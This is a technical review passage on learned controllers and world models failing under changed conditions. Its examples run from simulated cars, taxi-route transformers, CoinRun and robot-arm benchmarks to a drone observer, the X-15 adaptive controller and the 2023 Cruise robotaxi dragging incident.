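In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on camera images of a simulated car that drives at constant speed around a circular obstacle. The model compresses each image into a *latent state*, a short list of numbers, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the steering action. Like many real records, the training data contained no collisions.

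These data covered the area near the obstacle densely but included few different actions there, because most other actions would have caused a crash and the team had excluded every run that crashed. The model accurately predicted the results of the recorded actions, but near the obstacle its predictions barely changed with the steering. In the simulator, switching from full left to full right changes the next heading by about 7° everywhere. The model therefore predicted nearly the same result for safe and unsafe steering, which matters because the resulting states need different responses.

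When a model predicts almost the same next state for every action, the usual detectors of unfamiliar inputs also fail. A *nearest-neighbour* detector, for example, measures how far the predicted next state is from those in the training data, so a dangerous action gets almost the same score as a recorded one. Near the obstacle, the average nearest-neighbour score stayed below the alarm threshold however much the team changed the steering. Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble sometimes even fell as the action became less familiar, because they all had the same fault.

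Yu and colleagues prove when such a failure must occur. Consider an action at distance d from a recorded one. Suppose that this difference moves the true next state by at least m·d but the predicted one by at most L·d, where L is smaller than m. Let e be the model's error on the recorded action and s the amount by which that action's score is below the alarm threshold. If the score rises by at most K for each unit that the prediction moves, then the detector accepts every action for which

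(E + e)/(m − L) < d ≤ s/(K·L)

although the model's error there is greater than E. (The limits m and L must hold at that distance.) With m = 1, L = 0.1, K = 1, e = 0.05 and s = 0.1, the detector accepts all actions between 0.5 and 1 away, with errors above 0.4. Perfect accuracy on the recorded action would not help, since with e = 0 the range starts at 0.44. If L is 0.5, the range is empty, so the theorem no longer predicts a failure, though one could still occur.

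To make the model more responsive to actions, Yu and colleagues propose adding a penalty during training whenever the prediction's sensitivity to the action falls below a target. They apply it only to the best-covered part of the data (30% of it for the car), where the records constrain the model most. The penalty makes the prediction for an unfamiliar action differ from the training data, so a detector is more likely to flag it, but the model still does not learn the right response to that action.

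The team tested this with a safety filter. A controller proposed random actions, and whenever a detector raised an alarm, the filter replaced the action with the most familiar alternative it had sampled. They also tested filters on a real four-legged robot, using a model trained on one hour of collision-free remote-control driving. The robot's ensemble filter checked several steps ahead. *Flow matching*, the second detector in the table, transforms predicted states into a standard bell-curve distribution and flags those that land far from its centre.

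| System | Detector | Safe runs, ordinary model | Safe runs, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | Nearest neighbour | 60% | 80% |
| Simulated car | Flow matching | 91% | 96% |
| Simulated car | Ensemble | 38% | 44% |
| Real robot | Nearest neighbour | 24% | 38% |
| Real robot | Flow matching | 90% | 100% |
| Real robot | Ensemble | 15% | 75% |

The correction helped in every case, but the choice of detector often mattered more. The evidence from the robot is also weaker. Yu and colleagues report 50 runs per setting, and with so few runs, a difference as large as 90% against 100% would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The ensemble's percentages cannot come from 50 runs, because 15% of 50 is 7.5, and it is unclear how many runs they represent.

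In a third task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. When the team trained both the arm's policy and its filter inside the learned model, the correction reduced failures from 11.8% to 4.7%. Unfinished attempts rose from 1.3% to 5.3%, so part of the gain came from greater caution. The target also needed tuning. Raising it by half increased failures to 12.8%, slightly more than without the correction.

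### Correct next steps, inconsistent maps

A model can also predict single steps well without representing how the steps fit together. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan taxi journeys, without showing them a map. The turns they predicted were valid nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route between two intersections.

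Vafa and colleagues show why valid next steps are weak evidence that a model has learned a system's dynamics. In one example game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Only longer sequences of moves reveal that the program doesn't track the board.

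They therefore tested the taxi models on longer sequences. If two routes end at the same intersection, the same directions should be possible from there. If they end at different intersections, some sequence of directions should be possible from one but not the other. The models did poorly on these tests. The street map that the team reconstructed from each model's predictions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist.

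Because of this inconsistency, the models' route planning broke down when Vafa and colleagues introduced detours. The detours changed which states the models visited but left the streets the same, much as a cloned policy's own mistakes change the states it visits. A navigator with a consistent map could have planned a new route from wherever the detour led.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other researchers trained a model on planetary orbits, and it predicted trajectories accurately. They then adapted it to predict the forces on the planets from a small amount of data, but the formula they found to describe its predictions was nonsensical and bore no relation to Newton's law of gravity. Their method, called an *inductive bias probe*, tests how a model extrapolates from little data. Models that did better on these probes also did better after further training on new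 tasks that depend on the same laws.

The orbit model can still be useful for predicting more orbits of the same kind. But a controller steering a spacecraft has to predict the effect of an added force, and accurate trajectories don't show that a model can do this. Neither study tested a controller that regulates a physical quantity, so they show how a model can be wrong but not how much worse regulation would be as a result.

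### New layouts

Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, tested what happens when the room changes. He simulated several agents that must coordinate, for example to open two doors in the right order or to pass each other in a narrow corridor with a side bay. If two agents always move together in the demonstrations because they share a plan, a model may wrongly learn that one agent's movement causes the other's.

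Ghosh broke these links by replacing between 1% and 99% of the experts' actions with random ones. These replacements are interventions because they do not depend on the agents' plans. As the share of random actions rose, the models became much more accurate under an adversarial policy in the same room, with errors up to a hundred times smaller in one task. But for nearly optimal behaviour in the corridor, models trained on 99% random actions were much less accurate than those trained on 25% to 50%, because their data contained almost no such behaviour.

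Some of the models used a causal graph, estimated algorithmically from the data, to reduce the influence of irrelevant inputs. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs predicted better under the adversarial policy, but this correlation fell from 0.59 to −0.01 when Ghosh compared only models trained with the same share of random actions. The random actions had improved both the graphs and the predictions. The graph did roughly halve the error in one case, a stretched room that the model could only partly observe.

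He then ran the trained models in altered rooms without retraining them. He divided each model's error in the altered room by its error in the room it was trained in. The next table gives the average ratio for rotating, mirroring and stretching the two-door room.

| Model | Training-room error, 1% random actions | Training-room error, 99% random actions | Average ratio in new rooms, 99% random actions |
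|---|---|---|---|
| With causal graph | 1.04 | 0.050 | 61 |
| Without graph | 1.17 | 0.048 | 30 |
| With graph and recurrent memory | 1.25 | 0.078 | 7 |

With 1% random actions, the ratios were only between 1.1 and 3.6. Ghosh concludes that the models generalise to a new layout only if their training data came from nearly optimal behaviour.

The ratios do not support such a strong conclusion, because each one is relative to the model's error in its own training room. With 99% random actions, that error was about 20 times smaller. A ratio of 61 on a training-room error of 0.05 gives a new-room error of about 3, as does a ratio of 3 on a training-room error of 1.04. This comparison is rough, because the ratios are averages over several conditions and the table's training-room errors come from one of them. The models trained on exploratory data lost most of their advantage in the new rooms,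 but they may not have predicted worse there than the others. A few very large ratios also raise the averages; the median ratio across all models rose from 1.9 to 5.3 as the share of random actions went from 1% to 99%.

Every model had a ratio of about 1 in a mirrored corridor, with the bay on the other side. Ghosh does not treat this as evidence of broad generalisation, because mirroring barely affects an agent's position relative to the walls and the other agent. Predictions can also be poor when the ratio is 1. With 99% random actions, the graph-based model's mean squared error in the original corridor was about 28, on a scale where 1 corresponds to an error of one standard deviation.

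In another test, Ghosh kept the two-door room but changed the rule for walls, so that an agent that walked into one reappeared on the opposite side. The ratios were again about 1. He infers that the large ratios elsewhere came from unfamiliar coordinates rather than a fragile model of the dynamics. But the models had no chance to learn the new rule, so they must have kept predicting that walls stop agents. The ratios probably stayed near 1 because agents walked into walls too rarely for these mistakes to raise the average.

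Making the corridor's bay five times wider caused a large failure that the averages did not show. After training on 1% random actions, the model without a graph had a median error of 991 in the newly opened area and 13 in the rest of the corridor. Training on 50% random actions removed this difference. Exploratory data therefore helped with this change of layout, although it was associated with larger ratios after others.

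### From simulation to physical systems

A simulator lets researchers check a model's predictions against what actually happens. They can return to the same state and try an action missing from the recorded data, as Yu and colleagues did to compare the true effect of steering with the predicted one. They can also test every position in a room, or change one rule and keep everything else the same. These experiments show that a model can predict its training data accurately and still make large errors elsewhere, and in several cases they identify the cause.

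The effect of such errors on a physical system depends on how often its controller reaches the affected states, which a simulation cannot determine. Tests in a simulator can also create unrealistic states. Ghosh placed agents at rest in every part of the corridor, although they were almost always moving in the demonstrations, and this put the recurrent model at a disadvantage. Sensor noise can hide a fault. In the widened bay, noisy observations reduced the 75-fold difference in error to about threefold, because the errors elsewhere were already large.

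Of these experiments, only the trials with the four-legged robot were physical, and they used stationary obstacles and a fixed forward speed. Yu and colleagues found that changes in the camera images also affected the detectors, a problem their correction does not address. Tests on physical aircraft, covered in the next section, expose controllers to a wider range of changes.

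## Experiments that change the world after training

A direct way to test a learned regulator is to change one feature of its surroundings after training and compare its performance with that in unchanged conditions. A conventional controller should face the same change, because the change may make the task harder for any controller. Suppose a learned heating controller's average error rises from 0.2 to 1.0 °C after somebody opens a window. If a conventional PI controller's error rises from 0.3 to 1.1 °C, the open window probably explains the increase. If the PI controller's error stays at 0.3 °C, the learned controller's dependence on the old conditions is a more likely cause.

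### Learning the wrong cue or the wrong target

In *causal confusion*, a cloned policy relies on an input that accompanies the expert's actions but does not cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) showed that giving a driving policy extra inputs could make it drive worse. Suppose a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking well in the recordings, so a clone may learn to brake when the light is on. Once the clone is driving, the light comes on only after the clone has braked, so the clone may not brake for a pedestrian.

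The misleading input is often the previous action, a case that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. If a driver changes action only 10 times in 1,000 recorded steps, a policy that always repeats the previous action matches the recording 99% of the time, but it would never change action when controlling the car itself.

To address this problem, De Haan and colleagues trained a policy that can work with any subset of the inputs, then searched for the right subset by trying the policy out. With 20 inputs there are about a million subsets, and they validated the method only in simplified settings. The copycat study avoids the search by assuming that the previous action causes the failure, and its method needs no trials in the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai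 and colleagues (2023) instead vary the system's starting state to find which inputs to hide from the policy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control tasks, a cart that balances a pole and a jointed arm that reaches for a point.

A controller can also learn the wrong target. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still competently reached the end of the level, but it often missed the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so a perfect training score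 could not show which goal the agent had learned.

Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less common as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, though it had never seen one on the left. This small variation was enough to separate the coin from the end wall. *CoinRun* (2023) instead let an agent continue learning in the changed levels without reward information, and reports that the agent pursued the right target.

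### Robot policies in altered scenes

Many current robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements of a robot arm. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny changes in where the objects start. They therefore altered the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings.

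OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5 each succeeded in over 90% of the standard tests but failed almost completely when objects were moved or the task changed. OpenVLA and pi0 never succeeded once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while pi0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units. In one group of tasks with moved objects, pi0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never succeeded.

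Some failures suggest that the policies were repeating memorised movements. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, a policy still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it picked up the salad dressing as usual. If the scene already identifies the task, a policy can ignore the instruction without performing worse in training, just as the regulator in the two-bit example could ignore y while y always equalled x.

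*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies, changing seven features one at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent, including those for two versions of the policy OpenVLA-OFT. One version has a camera on the robot's wrist and another that views the whole scene, while the other version has only the scene camera.

| Changed feature | Average of ten policies | OpenVLA-OFT, both cameras | OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | pi0 |
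|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Scene camera's viewpoint | 28.5 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 30.5 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Image noise | 50.8 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 60.9 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| Lighting | 61.0 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Background | 67.5 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |

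Results varied widely around the average. When the lighting changed, for instance, success rates ranged from 4.4% for the original OpenVLA to 91.6% for a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks.

High scores on reworded instructions are also not good evidence that a policy understands language. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks but fell sharply on tasks with many steps. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the policies tended to fetch the original object.

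### Perception or control

These benchmarks only partly separate failures of perception from failures of control. If only the scene camera moves, the arm, the objects and the required movement stay the same, so a failure must come from how the policy interprets or uses the new images. Results with wrist cameras support this explanation. After a camera change, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of tests with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tests.

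A new starting pose changes both what the cameras show and which movements the arm must make. The wrist camera did not help in this case. The policy may estimate the arm's position incorrectly, or it may estimate it correctly but have learned no suitable movement from there. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving the policy the exact positions of the arm and the objects, or by giving a conventional motion planner the positions that the policy's vision system estimated.

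Policies from 2026 do better on these tests, and their gains provide some indirect evidence. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that expresses its movements relative to a local frame chosen from what it observes, instead of in fixed room coordinates. It succeeded in 69.7% of tests with a changed camera and 66.0% with a changed starting pose. The best of Fei and colleagues' ten policies on each test scored 66.4% and 50.3%. The paper explains that similar intentions can require very different movements in room coordinates. This could explain the gain with new starting poses, but not the gain with a moved camera, because moving the camera doesn't change the correct movement in room coordinates.

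*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares a new method, JAM, with a baseline on the same 1,506 altered tasks, using two underlying models. With the first model, when the camera moved, 71 tasks succeeded only with JAM and 9 only with the baseline, but JAM did not improve results when the starting pose changed. With the second model, JAM gained 45 tasks and lost 10 when the starting pose changed, but made little difference when the camera moved (31 gained, 28 lost). The two kinds of failure therefore seem to have at least partly different causes, though each task ran only once per policy.

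A drop in success is also easier to interpret if the test conditions are otherwise identical. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares each policy's performance in altered scenes with its performance in unaltered ones, using the same test software. According to *See What Matters* (2026), LIBERO-Plus sorts its tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four existing models could complete them. The levels therefore do not measure the physical size of the change.

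### A drone landing near a slope

*Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complete comparison on a physical drone that included conventional controllers. When a drone flies close to the ground, the airflow from its rotors interacts with the surface and produces an extra force, called *ground effect*, which can prevent a landing. The controller has to estimate and counteract this force.

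The researchers compared four controllers for the drone's altitude:

- A proportional-derivative (PD) controller reacts to the altitude error and its rate of change, but makes no estimate of the disturbance.
- PD with a network adds a learned correction. The network predicts the disturbance.
- PD with an *extended state observer* (ESO) uses no learning. The observer runs a simple model of the drone's motion alongside the real flight. If the measured altitude departs from the model's, the observer attributes the difference to a disturbance and adjusts its estimate.
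- Neural-ESO combines the two. A network makes a first estimate of the disturbance, and an observer estimates whatever the network got wrong.

The team trained the networks on landings over flat ground, then tested the controllers over flat ground, near a slope, and in fast figure-of-eight flights close to the ground, which create turbulence. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the altitude error, in centimetres, over five trials, or five laps for the fast flights.

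| Controller | Flat ground | Near a slope | Fast flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 10.95 ± 0.57 | – | 4.08 ± 1.03 |
| PD with network | 2.49 ± 0.15 | 3.74 ± 1.88 | 5.47 ± 0.56 |
| PD with observer | 1.84 ± 1.89 | 0.66 ± 0.10 | 1.91 ± 0.83 |
| Neural-ESO | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 1.53 ± 2.07 | 4.09 ± 0.21 |
| Neural-ESO, retrained | – | – | 0.89 ± 0.52 |

Over flat ground, the learned correction removed more than three-quarters of the PD controller's error. Near the slope, the same correction produced larger errors and strong oscillations. The observer without learning did best there, and Neural-ESO landed successfully with an error between those of the observer and the learned correction. In fast flight, the learned correction was worse than no correction. Zhang and colleagues write that Neural-ESO outperformed the PD controller in this test, but the average errors of the two were nearly equal.

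With only five trials and such large spreads, some of the differences are uncertain. Near the slope, the gap between Neural-ESO and the plain observer is 0.87 cm, less than its standard error of about 0.93 cm. The observer's advantage over the PD controller with a network is much clearer, at about 3.7 standard errors. The PD controller alone has no result near the slope, so the experiment does not show whether the learned correction still helped there.

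The slope caused trouble because the network's inputs did not include the shape of the ground. The network received altitude, vertical speed, previous thrust, roll and pitch, and the same five values could correspond to one force over flat ground and another near the slope. More flat-ground landings would not have helped, because the inputs would still not have distinguished the two cases.

### Limiting how sharply the correction can change

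In Neural-ESO, the total estimate of the disturbance is

f̂ = f_N + Δf̂

where f_N is the network's prediction and Δf̂ is the observer's estimate of the remainder. Because the observer keeps adjusting Δf̂, it can eventually cancel any constant error in f_N. It has more difficulty with an error that keeps changing. If the remainder changes at a steady rate r, the observer's equations imply that its estimate settles at a distance of

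3r/ω

from the true value, where ω measures how fast the observer reacts. With ω = 10 per second and a remainder that changes by 1 m/s² every second, the estimate is off by 0.3 m/s². A network that is wrong but steady does less harm than one whose errors change abruptly as the drone moves.

Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the network's *Lipschitz constant*, L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the inputs. They do this by restricting the size of each layer's weights during training. Unlike a low training error, the limit holds for every input, including those outside the training data. They prove that the errors of the whole loop stay bounded if the controller and observer react strongly enough relative to L. The proof assumes that the real disturbance does not change too fast, and it does not imply that the bound is small.

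A tight limit may prevent the network from fitting the real ground effect, because the network's output can then change only gradually. The team measured the altitude error for four limits.

| Limit L | Flat ground (cm) | Near a slope (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 ± 2.42 | 1.69 ± 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 1.53 ± 2.07 |
| 2.0 | 1.43 ± 2.11 | 2.59 ± 2.49 |

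Raising the limit L from 0.5 to 1.0 roughly halved the average error over flat ground and more than doubled it near the slope. On average, a limit of 0.2 was worse than 0.5 in both conditions, and 2.0 was worse than 1.0 in both. The team used 1.0 for its main results because flat-ground accuracy was its priority. A designer with data only from flat ground would also choose 1.0, and would have no measurements showing that 0.5 was better near a slope.

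### Learned controllers that coped

Learned controllers do not always do worse than conventional ones after a change. Agyei and Sarhadi (2026), in *Generalist AI Control*, trained a single network to imitate conventional controllers on 25 simulated systems, including a chemical reactor, an aircraft and two masses joined by a spring. Each conventional controller was a linear-quadratic regulator with an added integrator (LQI), designed for its own system. The network receives a label identifying the system it is controlling.

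They then limited how strongly the actuator could act, which they had not done in training. On the two-mass system, the control signal normally peaks at about 1.35 with both kinds of controller. With a limit of 0.5, the LQI controller oscillated heavily before settling, while the network tracked its target with little overshoot. With a limit of 0.25, the LQI controller diverged, but the network remained stable. The network also did better on the reactor when the control signal could only change slowly.

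A likely reason is *windup*, in which an integrator keeps adding up the error while the actuator is at its limit, then overreacts when the limit no longer applies. Agyei and Sarhadi identify windup in the reactor test. The network chooses its actions from only the last eight time steps, so it cannot accumulate error in this way. Engineers have standard protections against windup, but Agyei and Sarhadi do not describe any in their LQI controllers. The network therefore coped better than the controllers it had imitated, but the result does not show that it would beat a conventional controller designed for limited actuators. The lack of an integrator could also make the network worse at removing constant disturbances, according to the internal model principle.

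The actuator limits were new, but the masses probably stayed within the range of positions and speeds in the demonstrations, because the actuator was weak and the target jumped by only one unit, compared with up to 20 in training. The network also cannot control a system that was not in its training set, and it has no stability guarantee.

*Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies* (Schoch and Ryll, 2026) shows that learning can compensate for a wrong model. In the paper's simulation, a drone had to hover at a target while carrying a weight on a rod. The MPC planner's model left out the weight and had the wrong mass and inertia for the drone. The planner predicted only one second ahead, so it often set the weight swinging and detected the danger too late.

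They added a network that learned the missing dynamics and a *critic*, a network that estimates the long-term cost of an action. The planner minimises a blend of the two estimates:

blended cost = (1 − λ) · critic's estimate + λ · (immediate cost + blended cost at the next step)

The planner does not use the critic when λ = 1. Values of λ between about 0.9 and 0.98 worked best with learned critics, because lower values gave too little weight to the planner's own model.

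| Controller | Success rate | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with the incomplete model | 5% | 26,000 |
| Planner with learned dynamics and critic | 79% | 4,700 |
| Idealised adaptive controller | 94% | 5,600 |

In 300 randomised runs, the drone with the critic approached its target more slowly and kept the weight from swinging too far, while the drone with the ordinary planner tended to tip over and crash. Learned dynamics alone did not solve the task reliably. The adaptive controller, which does no learning, succeeded more often. It calculates its corrections from measured accelerations, which in this simulation had no noise or delay.

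Schoch and Ryll trained both networks with the weight attached, so the experiment does not test a change after training. Only the planner's original model was wrong. Testing with a heavier weight or a longer rod would show whether the critic had learned to fly carefully in general or to correct for this particular load. In a second task, stacking cubes with a robot arm, learned dynamics raised success from 36% to 40%, and adding a critic raised it to 94%. But the critic also received depth images and touch readings, so the gain did not come only from better estimates of long-term cost.

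### Varied training and online adaptation

A designer who expects conditions to change can vary them during training or let the controller adjust afterwards. Variation works well if one rule suits all the conditions, as "go to the coin" does in CoinRun. It is less useful if the controller's inputs don't distinguish the conditions. If slope landings were added to the drone network's training data, the network would have to compromise whenever the same five inputs occurred with two different forces. The observer in Neural-ESO avoids this problem because it measures the disturbance during flight.

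*Learning to Adapt* (Cao, Shen and Quan, 2026) combines the two remedies. The method repeatedly samples simulated systems with different masses and other properties, trains a copy of the controller briefly on each, and then moves the original's weights part of the way towards the average of the copies' weights. The aim is to find weights that can be adapted to a new system in a few training steps.

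On a simulated drone with 1.5 times the normal mass and inertia, this controller took ten steps to reach the level of performance that a controller trained from scratch on the heavier drone reached in about 50. On a pendulum, it became stable after five steps, while ordinary training had not matched it after 20. Variation alone did not explain the improvement, because the ordinary method failed to converge reliably when Cao and colleagues trained it on equally varied systems.

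They describe both tests as out of distribution, but only the pendulum test clearly is. The drone's training range extended 50% above and below its normal values, so a test at 1.5 times those values is exactly at the edge of that range. The pendulum was tested with a mass of 3.0 and a friction of 1.0, above the training maximums of 2.0 and 0.8.

Published benchmarks create a similar problem. *Libra-VLA* (2026) notes that LIBERO-Plus comes with a data set of 14,347 episodes, or about 31 hours of robot movement. A policy trained on those episodes has already encountered the kinds of change in the test, so a high score would show that varied training works, but not that the policy can handle new kinds of change.

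Retraining also makes an unfamiliar condition familiar. Zhang and colleagues recorded 30 seconds of fast flight and retrained the network on it, which reduced Neural-ESO's error in the same manoeuvre from 4.09 to 0.89 cm, less than half the plain observer's error. The drone could collect these data safely because the observer kept it stable while the network's predictions were poor. A controller that adapts without such protection may perform badly until it has learned enough, and Rohrs and colleagues showed in simulations that adaptation itself can destabilise a loop.

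An adapting controller may also fail to detect a change. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, altered simple grid worlds after training. In one, a different key began to open a door, so the agents' old behaviour stopped working and their scores dropped before they recovered. In another, lava that had ended the game became safe to cross, which opened a shortcut. Some agents found it, but others never did. The scores of those that missed it did not fall, because the old route still worked, but their regret rose because a better policy was now available.

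## Case reports from deployed controllers

Accident investigators usually cannot rerun events with one fault removed, so they must work out from records which of several faults mattered. Three cases with detailed public records are a research aircraft that broke up in 1967, a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and a fleet of robotaxis that stalled during a power cut in 2025. None can be compared with training data, because the aircraft's controller had no training data and the two robotaxi companies' accounts do not describe theirs. The cases can therefore show only whether a controller failed outside the conditions its designers had planned for.

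### An aircraft that tuned its own gain

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from dense air to the edge of space. Its control surfaces worked by deflecting air, so their effect depended on the *dynamic pressure*, the pressure of the oncoming air, which ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. The third aircraft, X-15-3, carried a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, that adjusted its own gain in flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the method:

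1. The pilot's stick set a target rate of rotation, and the controller moved the surfaces according to the gap between the target and the actual rate.
2. The controller raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, a sign that it was close to instability.
3. A *gain changer* measured this oscillation and adjusted the gain to keep it below a set size.

The designers could thus get a consistent response without knowing the aerodynamics accurately. But the method depended on the surfaces keeping up with the controller's commands and on the gain changer detecting the oscillation. The surfaces could move at no more than 26° per second. When the controller commanded a faster rate, they fell behind, and the extra lag weakened the damping. Large, slow signals could also saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation, causing the gain changer to raise the gain when it should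 have lowered it.

Excess gain is especially dangerous during descent. The loop's strength is roughly the controller's gain times the effectiveness of the surfaces. In very thin air, the gain rises to its maximum. If the aircraft then descends until the surfaces are ten times as effective, the gain must fall to a tenth to keep the loop equally strong. If the gain stays high, the loop can become unstable, as the room with two extra lags did when its gain exceeded 84.

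NASA reports two flights on which pilots briefly lost control of roll because the tail surfaces saturated. These surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large demand in one axis could leave no capacity for the other. One incident began with only a modest pitch command.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 to about 266,000 feet. The following times are from Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

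| Minutes and seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Arcing in a wingtip experiment disturbs the electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 2:58 | Adams switches to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
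| 4:30 | The adaptive controller starts to swing the surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The controller's violent oscillation began 36 seconds after Adams reported the spin, so it cannot have caused the spin. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident. The fault came from a motor that the crew was using for the first time on a high-altitude flight, and managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment. While the fault lasted, Adams had no reliable control. The controller's design made this worse by letting a failure in the control system interfere with the pilot's commands.

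The accident board speculated that Adams was prone to spatial disorientation. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, though this does not rule it out later in the flight. They point instead to the main attitude display, which had two modes. After Adams took manual control, his inputs fitted the mode that was not selected. He also had a very high workload and no backup instruments, and ground controllers kept telling him that the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues judge that he could very likely have recovered if the mission had been aborted at the first clear signs of malfunction.

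The evidence against the controller is much stronger for the period after the spin. A popular account by NASA describes an inverted dive at Mach 4.7 into thickening air, where a high gain does the most harm. The 1971 report and Barshi and colleagues both hold the controller responsible for the final breakup. According to the 1971 report, saturation removed damping and control, so the motions left over from the spin continued until they overloaded the structure, whereas Barshi and colleagues attribute the fatal loads to the oscillating control surfaces themselves. They add that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as the procedure required.

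Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, claims that all of the nearly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern adaptive controller. His simulations cannot support this. In his test of the modern controller, one control surface lost 80% of its effectiveness and an automatic outer loop controlled altitude and speed, whereas the X-15 3-65 accident involved electrical noise, faulty instruments and a pilot who had to interpret them. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data and simulation, and stress that the electrical, control and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion.

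The accident destroyed the only X-15 with the adaptive controller, and the other two aircraft used fixed gains, so no corrected version flew on an X-15. In its evaluation, NASA nevertheless rated the adaptive system superior for flights outside the atmosphere because it damped oscillations earlier during re-entry.

The X-15-3 accident is partly a case of a controller failing outside its design conditions. The saturation after the spin violated the gain changer's assumptions, but an electrical fault and a series of human decisions had already taken the aircraft outside those conditions. The failure mechanism also differs from the slow drift in Rohrs and colleagues' counterexample.

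### A collision that the software put in the wrong category

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then drove forward with her underneath.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, explains how the car's software chose a response after a collision. A *collision detection subsystem* made the choice based on who was involved, the location of the impact and its apparent severity. In many cases the response was to pull over out of traffic, and in others it was to stay in place. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision if nobody is under the car.

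Cruise commissioned a technical report from the engineering firm Exponent. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before they collided. The errors came afterwards. Carrier Management (2024) describes them:

1. The woman fell, and most of her body except her legs was outside the view of the lidar, the laser sensor that detects objects.
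2. The robotaxi's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped.
3. The software classified the frontal impact as a side collision, so it chose to pull over.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes a fourth error. The car misjudged its location and tried to reach the lane next to the kerb although it was already there, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour.

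The sources disagree about how hard the car braked. Cruise's recall report describes the braking as aggressive, while Carrier Management's summary of Exponent's findings says the car slowed only marginally, a fraction of a second before impact. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. But this disagreement concerns the first impact, and the decision to move again came after the car had stopped.

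The error resembles the harmful mergers described in the section on compression. The software treated a glancing blow from the side and a person under the car alike, although they need opposite responses. The car had tracked the pedestrian a moment earlier, so its sensors had supplied information that might have distinguished the two cases.

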